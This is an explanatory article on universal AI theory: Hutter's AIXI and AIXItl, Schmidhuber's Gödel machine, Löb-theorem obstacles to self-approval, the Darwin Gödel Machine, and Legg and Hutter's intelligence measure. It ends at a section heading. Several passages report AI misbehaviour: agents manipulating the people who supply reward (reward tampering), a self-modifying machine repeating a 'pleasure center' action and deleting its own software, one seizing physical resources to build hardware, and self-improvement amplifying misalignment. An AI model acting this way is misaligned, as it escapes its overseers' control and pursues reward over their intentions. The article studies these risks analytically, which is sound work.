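# Universal AI theory from 2000 to 2008: AIXI, the Gödel machine and Shane Legg's thesis

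## What is AIXI, and how does it choose its actions?

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of what an ideally intelligent machine would do. Its core dates from 2000 to 2008 and comes largely from IDSIA, an AI research institute in Manno, near Lugano in Switzerland. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, defined an ideal agent with unlimited computing power and named it AIXI. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group Hutter joined, designed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite itself once it has proved that the rewrite helps. Shane Legg, Hutter's doctoral student and later a co-founder of DeepMind, worked with Hutter to turn AIXI into a measure of intelligence. He ended his 2008 thesis by urging people to prepare for superintelligent machines.

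Hutter published AIXI in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The name is a plain spelling of AIξ, the symbol in his formulas, which uses the Greek letter xi. By December he was at IDSIA and had written a shorter version, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. His 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the theory in full. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Hutter and Legg, treats Universal AI as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

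AIXI is Hutter's definition, in one equation, of the best behaviour in a world that the agent does not know. It needs unlimited computing power, and Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, uses a thought experiment to explain why such a definition is still useful. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be trivial, since a machine could search every line of play. Driving a car would still be hard, because nobody has stated exactly what problem the driver is solving. Hutter offers AIXI as that missing statement.

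### Agents, programs and predictions

In Hutter's setting, an agent repeatedly sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a reward. For a robot, the action might be a limb movement and the observation a camera image. The reward is a number; in chess it could be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on all other turns. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far, and the agent aims to maximize its total reward over its lifetime. Hutter expected that people would usually supply the reward, and he saw that a clever agent might manipulate them to get more of it, a form of what researchers now call reward tampering.

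An agent that knows how its environment works, including the probabilities, can calculate its best action. It looks ahead through the tree of possible futures, averaging over the environment's possible responses and choosing the best action at each of its own turns. Decision theorists had this method decades before Hutter, who says there is nothing remarkable in it. To handle the harder case of an agent that does not know its environment, Hutter needed a list of all the environments it could be in and a principled way of weighting them.

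Both come from the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. Every environment that follows computable rules corresponds to some program on such a machine. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million ones has very low complexity, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because no description of it is much shorter than the record itself. Using a different universal machine changes these lengths by at most a constant, roughly the size of a program that translates between the two machines.

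Ray Solomonoff based a method of prediction on program length. If the program for a universal machine is chosen by coin flips, the chance of getting a particular program of *n* bits is 2 to the minus *n*. Solomonoff induction keeps every program whose output agrees with the data so far, weights each by this chance, and combines their predictions of what comes next. Shorter programs, which represent simpler hypotheses, therefore count for more. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that if the data come from any computable probability distribution, the predictions converge to the true probabilities. Hutter considered this a solution to the problem of prediction, if computing time is ignored.

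AIXI is Hutter's extension of Solomonoff's method from passive prediction to agents, whose actions affect their later observations and rewards.

### The equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes AIXI in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *k* is the current turn, and *m* is the last turn of the agent's life. The symbols *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards. *U* is the universal machine, and *q* is a program that serves as the environment.

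The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program *q* that, given the whole sequence of actions, outputs exactly the matching observations and rewards. Turns 1 to *k* − 1 have already happened, so the matching requirement removes every program that would have produced a different past. Each remaining program has weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is its length. The square bracket holds the total reward from turn *k* to turn *m* in one possible future. The alternating sums and maxima are the look-ahead from decision theory. They average over what the environment might return, choose the best next action given what it returned, and repeat this up to turn *m*. The "arg max" at the front selects the action with the highest weighted total, and AIXI takes that action.

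AIXI learns by dropping programs from the sum as soon as they contradict the history, so the formula needs no separate learning rule. It also needs no special treatment of chance, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

Suppose, for example, that only two programs still fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits, with weights of 1/8 and 1/32 (real programs would be far longer). Only action A earns a reward of 1 under the 3-bit program, and only action B does under the 5-bit program. Two turns remain. Whichever action the agent takes next, the reward will show which program is correct, so the agent is sure to earn 1 on the final turn.

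| Next action | Total reward if the 3-bit program is true (weight 4/32) | Total reward if the 5-bit program is true (weight 1/32) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 9/32 |
| B | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 6/32 |

AIXI takes A. If A gives a reward of 1, the 5-bit program is ruled out and AIXI repeats A. If A gives no reward, the 3-bit program is ruled out and AIXI switches to B. Dividing the weighted totals by the combined weight of 5/32 turns them into ordinary expected rewards, 1.8 for A and 1.2 for B. Hutter omits this step because it never changes which action has the higher expected reward. A fixed plan of playing A twice would be worth only 8/32. The remaining 1/32 of A's total comes from being able to change course, which is how AIXI can come to explore without being instructed to.

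The formula leaves one important choice open, the lifetime *m*. Hutter found a world in which an infinite lifetime, though tidier, fails badly. In that world, working *s* days in a row earns up to *s*² days of paid holiday, but the work itself is unpaid. An agent with 110 days to live does best to work for 10 and then rest for 100. An immortal agent can always do better by working a little longer before it stops, so it never stops and earns nothing. This happens even if the agent knows the rules perfectly. Hutter said he did not know whether the choice of horizon was a detail or a central problem.

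### What Hutter proved and what he expected

In the April 2000 paper, Hutter proved that AIXI's predicted probabilities converge to the true ones if the environment is computable. The squared differences between them, summed over every turn of an endless life, have a finite expected total, with a bound proportional to the environment's Kolmogorov complexity plus a constant. Because the total is finite over infinitely many turns, the differences must shrink towards zero.

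The convergence holds only along the history that actually occurs. An agent chooses by comparing actions, and it may stay permanently wrong about the ones it never tries. In the December report, Hutter conceded that accurate predictions therefore do not guarantee that AIXI's actions approach the best ones.

In April 2002, Hutter proved two results about AIXI's actions in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. One is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This follows because AIXI maximises a weighted average of its rewards across all environments, and every environment has a positive weight. A policy that never did worse and sometimes did better would have a higher average than the maximum, which is impossible. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality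 as a minimum requirement for an optimal agent, but he and Jan Leike later proved that it is trivial in this setting because every policy meets it.

Hutter's more substantial result covers a wider family, the Bayes-mixture agents. Such an agent gives a positive weight to each environment in some class and maximises its expected reward under those weights. AIXI is the Bayes-mixture agent whose class contains all computable environments. Hutter calls a policy self-optimising if its average reward approaches the best achievable in the true environment, whichever member of the class that is. He proved that if a class has a self-optimising policy, the Bayes-mixture agent for that class is self-optimising too.

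The argument compares agents by their shortfall, the reward each misses relative to an agent that knew the environment from the start. The mixture agent has the smallest weighted average shortfall of all policies. So if some rival's shortfall per turn shrinks to zero in every environment, the mixture agent's average shortfall per turn must too. Since each environment has a fixed positive weight, the mixture agent's shortfall per turn must then shrink to zero in each one. The theorem covers prediction tasks, repeated games, slot machines with unknown odds, and "ergodic" worlds, in which an agent can always recover from a mistake. It does not guarantee that the shortfall shrinks quickly. The bound for the true environment is the rival's average shortfall divided by that environment's weight, so if the weight is 2 to the minus 100, the bound is about 10³⁰ times the rival's average shortfall.

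Hutter did not prove his central thesis. He wrote in 2000 that "we expect AIξ to be universally optimal", meaning that no program could learn significantly faster, counted in turns of interaction. His grounds were that the model has no parameters to tune, that its predictions converge, that an agent with perfect predictions would be optimal, and that Solomonoff's method is about as good as any predictor can be. He presented these as reasons for hope. The 2003 version includes the sentence among its numbered theorems but labels it a "claim", and the sentence still begins with "We expect". Part of the difficulty was defining optimality for an agent, since, as Hutter put it, "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove".

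### Heaven and hell

A simple example shows why. It has two worlds, each with two possible actions. In the first world, opening with action 1 leads to heaven, where every turn gives a reward of 1, and opening with action 0 leads to hell, where every turn gives a reward of 0. In the second world, the effects are reversed. Nothing the agent does after its first move makes any difference.

An agent that knows which world it is in collects a total reward of *m* over *m* turns. An agent that does not know must still choose a first action, and whichever it chooses, it ends up with zero in one of the two worlds. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its expected loss is half the reward in both worlds.

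A general guarantee for AIXI would require its average reward to approach the best achievable in every computable environment. The heaven and hell environments are computable and very simple, but for any policy there is one of them in which the shortfall never shrinks, however long the agent lives. No policy is therefore self-optimising across all computable environments, so the theorem about Bayes mixtures gives no such guarantee for AIXI itself. Faster learning would not help, because the first reward already reveals which environment the agent is in, and by then it is too late to use that knowledge. Weather forecasters don't face this problem, because a bad forecast doesn't change the weather.

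Besides the risk of irreversible mistakes, an agent may need many attempts to succeed even in a simple world. Hutter describes a world that works like a combination lock, where one action out of a very large number gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. Any policy may have to try nearly every action. If the right one takes 20 bits to describe, that can mean about a million failures, whereas the error bound for predicting a fixed sequence of the same complexity is around 28.

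Hutter responded by proposing a weaker standard, which counts bad decisions instead of lost reward and judges each one from the position the agent is actually in. He argued that an agent should not be blamed too harshly for a single wrong decision that it had no means of getting right. Under this standard, choosing hell is one error, and the agent makes no more after that because all actions in hell are equally good. He claimed that AIXI's share of wrong decisions would tend to zero in every environment "of relevance", a qualifier he added in case strange exceptions turned up.

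According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in any computable environment, but work by Laurent Orseau and by Leike and Hutter showed that this is false in general. The weights AIXI gives to possible environments depend on the choice of universal machine, and with a bad choice it never converges to optimal behaviour. The known remedy is to add deliberate exploration, which makes it a different agent from AIXI. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that one were true.

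### AIXItl, the version that a computer could run

No computer, however fast, can run AIXI. Calculating the weights requires knowing which programs reproduce the history. Some programs run for a very long time before they output anything, and no general method can distinguish a slow program from one that will never output another symbol. A computer can run all programs for longer and longer and add up the weights of those that have matched so far. Hutter shows that the resulting guesses at the best action eventually settle on the right one. But there is no way to tell when they have settled, so the agent would never know when to act.

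Hutter's computable variant, AIXItl, limits policies to *l* bits in length and *t* steps of computation per turn. He had considered limiting the environment programs instead, but the resulting agent only beats brute-force planners, which play poor chess under a realistic time limit. The idea is to run every permitted policy on every turn and use the best suggestion. Hutter compares this to having monkeys type until one produces Shakespeare, and the hard part is recognising which policy has made the best suggestion.

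AIXI's own measure, the weighted future reward, would be the ideal test, but it is uncomputable, so Hutter requires each candidate program to output an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow if it keeps choosing the actions. A worthless program could otherwise win every turn by printing an enormous estimate, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a formal proof that their estimate never exceeds the true weighted value. Before the first turn, AIXItl generates every string up to a chosen proof length, checks which are valid proofs of this kind, and keeps the corresponding programs if they are short enough. On each turn, it runs all the remaining programs for *t* steps, sets the estimate of any that fail to finish to zero, and carries out the action with the highest estimate.

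Hutter proved that AIXItl always acts on an estimate at least as high as that of any policy that is within the limits and has a proof of the permitted length. AIXItl ranks policies by guaranteed reward, which may differ from the reward they would actually earn.

Each turn takes computing time of order *t*·2^*l*, because there are about 2^*l* programs of length *l*. If each candidate gets a millionth of a second, a turn takes about one second with policies of 20 bits and 36 years with 50 bits. With 100 bits, roughly a dozen characters of text, it takes some 40 million billion years, about three million times the age of the universe. These figures leave out the search for proofs, which also grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A proof about a program is normally much longer than the program, and for proofs of 1,000 bits the number of strings to check has 302 digits.

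Later programs modelled on AIXI lack the proofs and most of the generality. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, which Hutter reported on in 2012, combines a data-compression method with random sampling of possible futures. It learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules.

Hutter lists several limitations of AIXItl that remain even if its running time is ignored. A policy may act well but be unable to justify its actions with a high estimate in the time allowed. Its estimates may be sound but have no proof, or only one that is too long. And since control can pass from one policy to another on any turn, the new policy may be unable to continue a strategy that the previous one began.

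## How was the Gödel machine meant to improve itself, and could it work?

AIXItl's proof search is fixed, so nothing it learns can make it faster. In *Gödel Machines*, a report he revised until December 2006, Schmidhuber (2003) described a general problem solver that can rewrite any of its own code, including the part that looks for useful rewrites. By his estimate, the slowdowns built into AIXItl typically far exceed a factor of 10^1000, and a program that can rewrite its own proof search could in principle remove them. He named the machine after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to their own provability.

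### The parts of the machine

The machine runs on an ordinary computer and has a single lifetime. Its initial software has two parts that share computing time. The first is a problem solver that interacts with the environment. It can be any program, such as a standard learning algorithm or AIXItl, and need not perform well. The second is a proof searcher that looks for a program to replace the current software, together with a proof that the replacement is worth making.

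The designers give the machine a list of axioms to use in its proofs. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the contents of memory, what resources computing and acting use, and which inputs count as reward. Others state what the designers know about the environment, which may be only that it follows some computable probability distribution. The list also covers the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, and the complete initial software. A program can contain a full description of itself, just as programmers can write programs that print their own code. Finally, the list includes the utility function, which is the formula for what the machine should maximise. Schmidhuber's standard example is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life, but he allows any goal that a designer can write as a formula.

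The searcher tries out "proof techniques", which are programs that generate proofs, because a short program can sometimes produce a long proof. A technique can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines or delete a line. It can also read part of the machine's memory and add the contents to the proof as a fact about that moment, since running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it does. None of these instructions can add an invalid line, so a finished proof needs almost no checking.

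The search succeeds when a proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)]$$

Here *u* is the utility function, and *s* and *Env* are the states of the machine and its environment at *t*₁, a time in the near future. The switchbit is one bit of memory, and the symbol ⊕ means that this bit takes the value shown while the rest of the state stays the same. The proposed program takes over if the bit is 1, and the machine carries on searching if it is 0. The theorem therefore states that switching now is worth more than continuing to search. A checking routine confirms that *t*₁ has not yet passed, sets the bit to 1, waits until *t*₁ is over and starts the new program. That program may overwrite everything except a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

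### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that whenever the Gödel machine carries out a rewrite, doing so has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This addresses the concern that accepting the first improvement it finds could make the machine miss a better one.

The proof takes only a few lines. If the bit stays at 0, the search continues, so the value of leaving it at 0 already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of them were better, the target theorem would be false, and Schmidhuber assumes that a machine with consistent axioms could not have proved it. The value of the new program also includes the effects of any changes it goes on to make, so the proof doesn't have to treat later rewrites separately.

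The theorem nearly restates the target theorem, and its guarantee is only as strong as what the designers supply. "Optimal" means optimal according to the given utility function. The axioms must be true as well as consistent, because consistent but false axioms can yield a proof that a harmful rewrite is useful. The comparison also depends on the initial searcher, so a better program that this searcher would never reach does not count. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

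Schmidhuber gives an example in which finding one is easy. The initial problem solver is AIXItl, which goes through a very long set-up phase before its first action. In its world, pressing a lever repeatedly earns the most reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that breaking off the set-up to start pressing is worth more than continuing it, without calculating the value of either option.

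### What "optimal order" hides

Most proofs would be much harder to find. The searcher begins by giving every proof technique a probability, then divides its time in proportion. If techniques are built from two possible instructions, each equally likely, every extra instruction halves a technique's probability. The search runs in phases, each about twice as long as the last. A technique of three instructions has a probability of 1/8, so it gets one computing step in the third phase, two in the fourth and four in the fifth. If it needs four steps to produce its proof, it succeeds in the fifth phase, by which point the whole search has used at most about 60 steps.

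In general, the search takes roughly *f*/*P* steps to succeed with a technique that needs *f* steps and has probability *P*. Schmidhuber describes the search as having an optimal order of complexity because the factor 1/*P* does not grow as the tasks get harder. Computer scientists usually ignore such constant factors when they compare how algorithms scale. But for a technique of 100 instructions, this constant is 2^100, or about 10^30. Even if the technique runs in a millionth of a second, the search takes about 40 million billion years, as long as AIXItl needs for one turn with policies of 100 bits.

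Schmidhuber answered that the Gödel machine, unlike AIXItl, can rewrite its searcher to remove the slowdown. But the slow search still has to find the first such rewrite. He suggested giving the machine useful theorems as extra axioms so that it would not have to prove them, but left open which theorems to choose. After a first success, the machine can also spend half its search time on techniques that build on the one that worked.

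### Improvements that have no proof

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The Gödel machine must therefore ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, even if it has unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber accepted this, and also that in some environments the machine could never prove any target theorem. He replied that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". He also argued that the best-known impossibility results concern infinite classes of programs and matter little to a machine that meets a limited number of events in its lifetime.

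The comparison with humans is weak, because engineers routinely improve things without proofs. They try a change, measure the result and undo it if it fails. Schmidhuber had built a learner on this principle in the 1990s, using his "success-story algorithm", which let a program modify its own way of learning and periodically undid the modifications that had not led to faster reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because measuring past results does not necessarily favour the changes that are provably best.

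### Keeping the same goal

Requiring proof also protects the machine's goal. People asked Schmidhuber whether the machine could swap its utility function for a bogus one that would give it huge rewards. He answered that it could not, because the machine uses its present utility function to evaluate every rewrite, including a rewrite of that function. It can change its goal only if it can prove that the change is better by the standard of the old goal.

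This mattered to safety researchers because people who check a program before it starts cannot check everything it may later turn itself into. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit formerly called the Singularity Institute, called the property he wanted "stable self-modification". An agent with this property keeps the same goals, and the same constraints on its behaviour, as it becomes more capable.

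A machine that reliably keeps its goal will do so even if the goal is bad. If the goal is total reward, the machine will keep it even where reward tampering is the best way to achieve it. Schmidhuber mentioned a machine that gets the most reward by repeating one "pleasure center-activating action" forever, and that may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to repeat the action faster. He called environments that reward this behavior uninteresting. He also imagined a machine with a 100-year life that proves it should spend 10 years building faster hardware from the physical resources around it.

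### Löb's theorem and the approval of successors

It is doubtful whether a Gödel machine could approve even an ordinary upgrade. The upgraded program would usually also act on proofs, so the current program would have to show that acting on those future proofs is a good idea. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 was an obstacle to such approval.

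In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) examined the difficulty for an agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. It accepts an alternative only when given a proof, in some formal theory *T*, that the alternative is at least as good as the default. Anyone who believes that everything *T* proves is true can see that this design never does worse than the default.

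The agent can approve a successor of the same design by the same argument only if *T* itself contains the premise that whatever *T* proves is true. Applied to the false statement 0 = 1, this premise implies that *T* never proves 0 = 1 and is therefore consistent. But Gödel showed that a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Löb's theorem is more general. If *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true" for some statement *S*, then *T* also proves *S*. A theory that proved this conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

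Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger of such trust with the "procrastination paradox". An agent's goal is to press a button, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. The goal seems safe either way, so the agent waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none ever presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares concluded that the obstacle applies to Gödel machines and found a second problem in the target theorem. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves anything, so the machine cannot rule out that staying unchanged would lead it by luck to the best possible action. It therefore cannot prove, in general, that a rewrite is strictly better than no rewrite. The lever example avoids both problems because the new program needs no proof searcher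 and already earns the most its world allows. A rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher is harder to justify than Schmidhuber expected, since finding proofs sooner helps only if acting on them is good.

The known ways around the obstacle all give something up. Each successor can use a slightly weaker theory, but a machine that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. Benja Fallenstein constructed an endless sequence of theories in which each justifies trusting the next. This works for claims that a computer could check one moment at a time, such as that the AI does not destroy the world up to any given time. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) considered restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, but this would abandon Schmidhuber's main aim.

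More recent work has moved away from strict proof. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketch conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time. But probabilities alone do not solve the problem, since Fallenstein had already shown that an earlier probabilistic system suffered from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

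### From proofs to tests

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, tried to build a Gödel machine that used proofs. By 2011, he and Schmidhuber had built a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, to run a first implementation. They wrote about the project again in a 2012 book. In its *Introduction*, Wang and Goertzel described the model as "theoretically optimal under certain assumptions".

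In October 2013, Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that the construction was still under way. His system, Sleight, gave a running program about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect and change itself. A program could cripple itself but could not crash the virtual machine. Steunebrink was still working on describing the system's operation in a form it could reason about, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would handle code that was running while they reasoned about it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) dates the first feasible implementations to the arrival of powerful language-model agents, and the best-documented of these does not use proofs.

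In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered it impossible in practice to prove most changes to an AI system beneficial. A new tool, for example, may help or hinder a coding agent, depending on how its language model was trained. Their system therefore tests each change. It starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with some Python code that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy then takes a coding test. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive, even if it scored worse than the agent it was copied from.

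The system picks the next parent from the whole archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Zhang and colleagues ran this loop 80 times on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench, which uses real software problems in Python, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They also tested the best agents with other language models and on the benchmark that wasn't used to develop them.

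| Test | Initial agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 3.5 | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

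The improvements included more precise editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and uses a language model to choose the best. Both self-modification and the archive mattered. When the initial agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off, and when the system kept only the latest agent, one bad change made further progress harder. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The language model and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed fixed throughout, so the system falls well short of Schmidhuber's aim of a program that can rewrite everything.

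It also assumes that an agent which scores well on coding tests will be good at improving itself. Wang and colleagues published the Huxley-Gödel Machine in October 2025. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by the productivity of a whole "clade", a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. This measure is closer to the target theorem, in which the value of a rewrite includes the later rewrites it makes possible, but it is still an estimate. Work in 2026 has extended the approach. A system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications, and the agents in *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) share experience.

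If the axioms are true, a proof of a target theorem accounts for all the consequences of a rewrite for the rest of the machine's life, whereas a test covers only the tasks in it, and even those results can be partly luck. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, although the initial agent scored about the same on both. Choosing the highest scorer from many agents probably favored some that got lucky on the search tasks.

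Relying on tests also removes the protection that Schmidhuber's design gave to the goal, because a coding score shows little about what else has changed in an agent. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark does not measure safety, repeated self-improvement could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every change and found no sign of harmful behaviour. For future systems, they suggest including an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it if necessary.

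## How did Legg and Hutter define intelligence, and does the definition hold up?

In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) looked for a measure of intelligence that would apply to any system, including people, dogs, robots and prediction programs. He and Hutter began with about 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. Most of the psychologists' definitions describe an individual dealing with an environment, and they imply a goal because they mention success or adaptation. They also stress learning, which matters only if the individual does not fully know the environment in advance. Legg combined these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

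The definition doesn't list particular abilities. Legg thought reasoning and planning help an agent achieve goals, but he saw no reason to require them of a machine that succeeds in some other way. He also distinguished intelligence from experience, since someone who solves a hard problem immediately may have seen it before. Trying every possibility blindly may also solve the problem eventually. He thought the important thing was to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows.

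### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the definition a mathematical form, which the thesis writes as:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of an agent π. *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in μ. The environment determines what earns reward, so it also sets the goal. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

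Because Legg and Hutter cap the total reward an environment can give, they don't have to choose a lifetime for the agent, a choice Hutter had left open for AIXI. Some environments give rewards early and others late, and the sum over environments includes both kinds.

The definition needs weights because infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight. Legg chose to favour simple ones so that agents would, on average, gain from using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. He illustrates this with a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note, and after a dozen rounds any sensible player says "yes" every time. In round 13, unknown to the player, the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes". A player who had not noticed the pattern might survive, but Legg would not call that player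 more intelligent. A good measure should therefore average over many environments and give more weight to those that a sensible agent would expect.

Hutter had already ranked agents by their expected reward under AIXI's weights, and Υ expresses the same ranking. AIXI scores highest because Hutter defined it as the agent that maximises this quantity (Legg adjusts the definition slightly to fit the cap on reward), so its top score is no evidence that the formula measures intelligence. Legg's case depends on how he got from the experts' definitions to the formula, and on whether the formula ranks simpler agents sensibly.

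The definition mostly holds up. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that records which action brought the most reward after each observation generally scores higher, and remembering more turns or planning further ahead raises the score again. But Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score below a program that can learn only to predict endless zeros or endless ones, because those environments are much simpler than chess. Legg conceded that this is counter-intuitive, but thought it happened only with extremely specialised machines.

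### Changing the universal machine

A program's length depends on the universal Turing machine that runs it, which Legg calls the reference machine. Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits on machine 1. Machine 2 reverses the order, so C has the shortest program. A generalist earns 0.5 in every environment, while a specialist earns 1 in C and nothing elsewhere.

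| Environment | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score on machine 1 | | | 0.4375 | 0.125 |
| Score on machine 2 | | | 0.4375 | 0.5 |

The generalist wins easily on machine 1 and loses on machine 2, although neither agent has changed. Changing the machine alters complexities by at most a constant number of bits, but here two bits are enough to reverse the ranking.

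The choice of universal machine affects AIXI because it determines AIXI's prior, the weights it gives to possible environments before it has any evidence. If the generalist's and specialist's policies were the only two available, an AIXI built on machine 2 would adopt the specialist's and score just 0.125 on machine 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a general version of this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any way of scoring intelligence, some choice of machine gives an AIXI whose score is as close as you like to the lowest possible. They also proved that any computable policy, including one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score on some machine.

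Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior". It takes any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and assigns a high weight, say 99%, to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against this world, so the weight stays at 99%. Deviating can then be worth at most about 1% of the maximum reward, and AIXI will follow the policy as long as it expects to earn more than that by doing so. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will too, which is worse than guessing at random.

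Pareto optimality doesn't solve this problem, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. In the table, neither agent rules the other out, since neither does at least as well as the other everywhere. A third agent that scored 0.4 in all three environments would fail the test, because the generalist scores higher in each. But the class of all computable environments also contains one that leads both agents to the point where they first act differently, then rewards the weaker agent's action forever and punishes every other action. The generalist does worse there. Leike and Hutter can build such an environment to favor any policy over any rival.

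They concluded that no optimality result for AIXI remains that is both non-trivial and independent of the choice of machine.

### Can a natural machine rescue the measure?

Legg had recognized the problem in 2008. He suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, and expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. The machines behind the bad priors do look contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they "should be considered unnatural", but it is hard to define what counts as natural. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of weights he sought does not exist.

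Another idea is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. This leaves open which machine should be the standard, and it can still allow machines that produce dogmatic priors. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the machine behind a 99% dogmatic prior needs only about 7 extra bits to simulate the standard one, and the program for the opposite direction is also short if the policy is simple, such as doing nothing.

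The neuroscientist Peter Dayan suggested to Legg that agents could keep their memories from one test environment to the next, and so learn the machine's biases. This should help an agent that explores, but a dogmatic AIXI would gain little because it would keep avoiding the actions that could correct it.

Adding exploration to AIXI, as Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does, deals with the cause more directly. BayesExp's average shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks to zero on any universal machine. But this standard, like Hutter's weaker one, compares an agent only with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent can meet it by falling into a trap. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it predicts are likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

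The appeal to natural machines is a reasonable working assumption, but nobody has proved it. The formula defines a family of measures, one for each reference machine, so a claim that one agent is more intelligent than another means little unless it holds under many of them.

### Legg's answers to his critics

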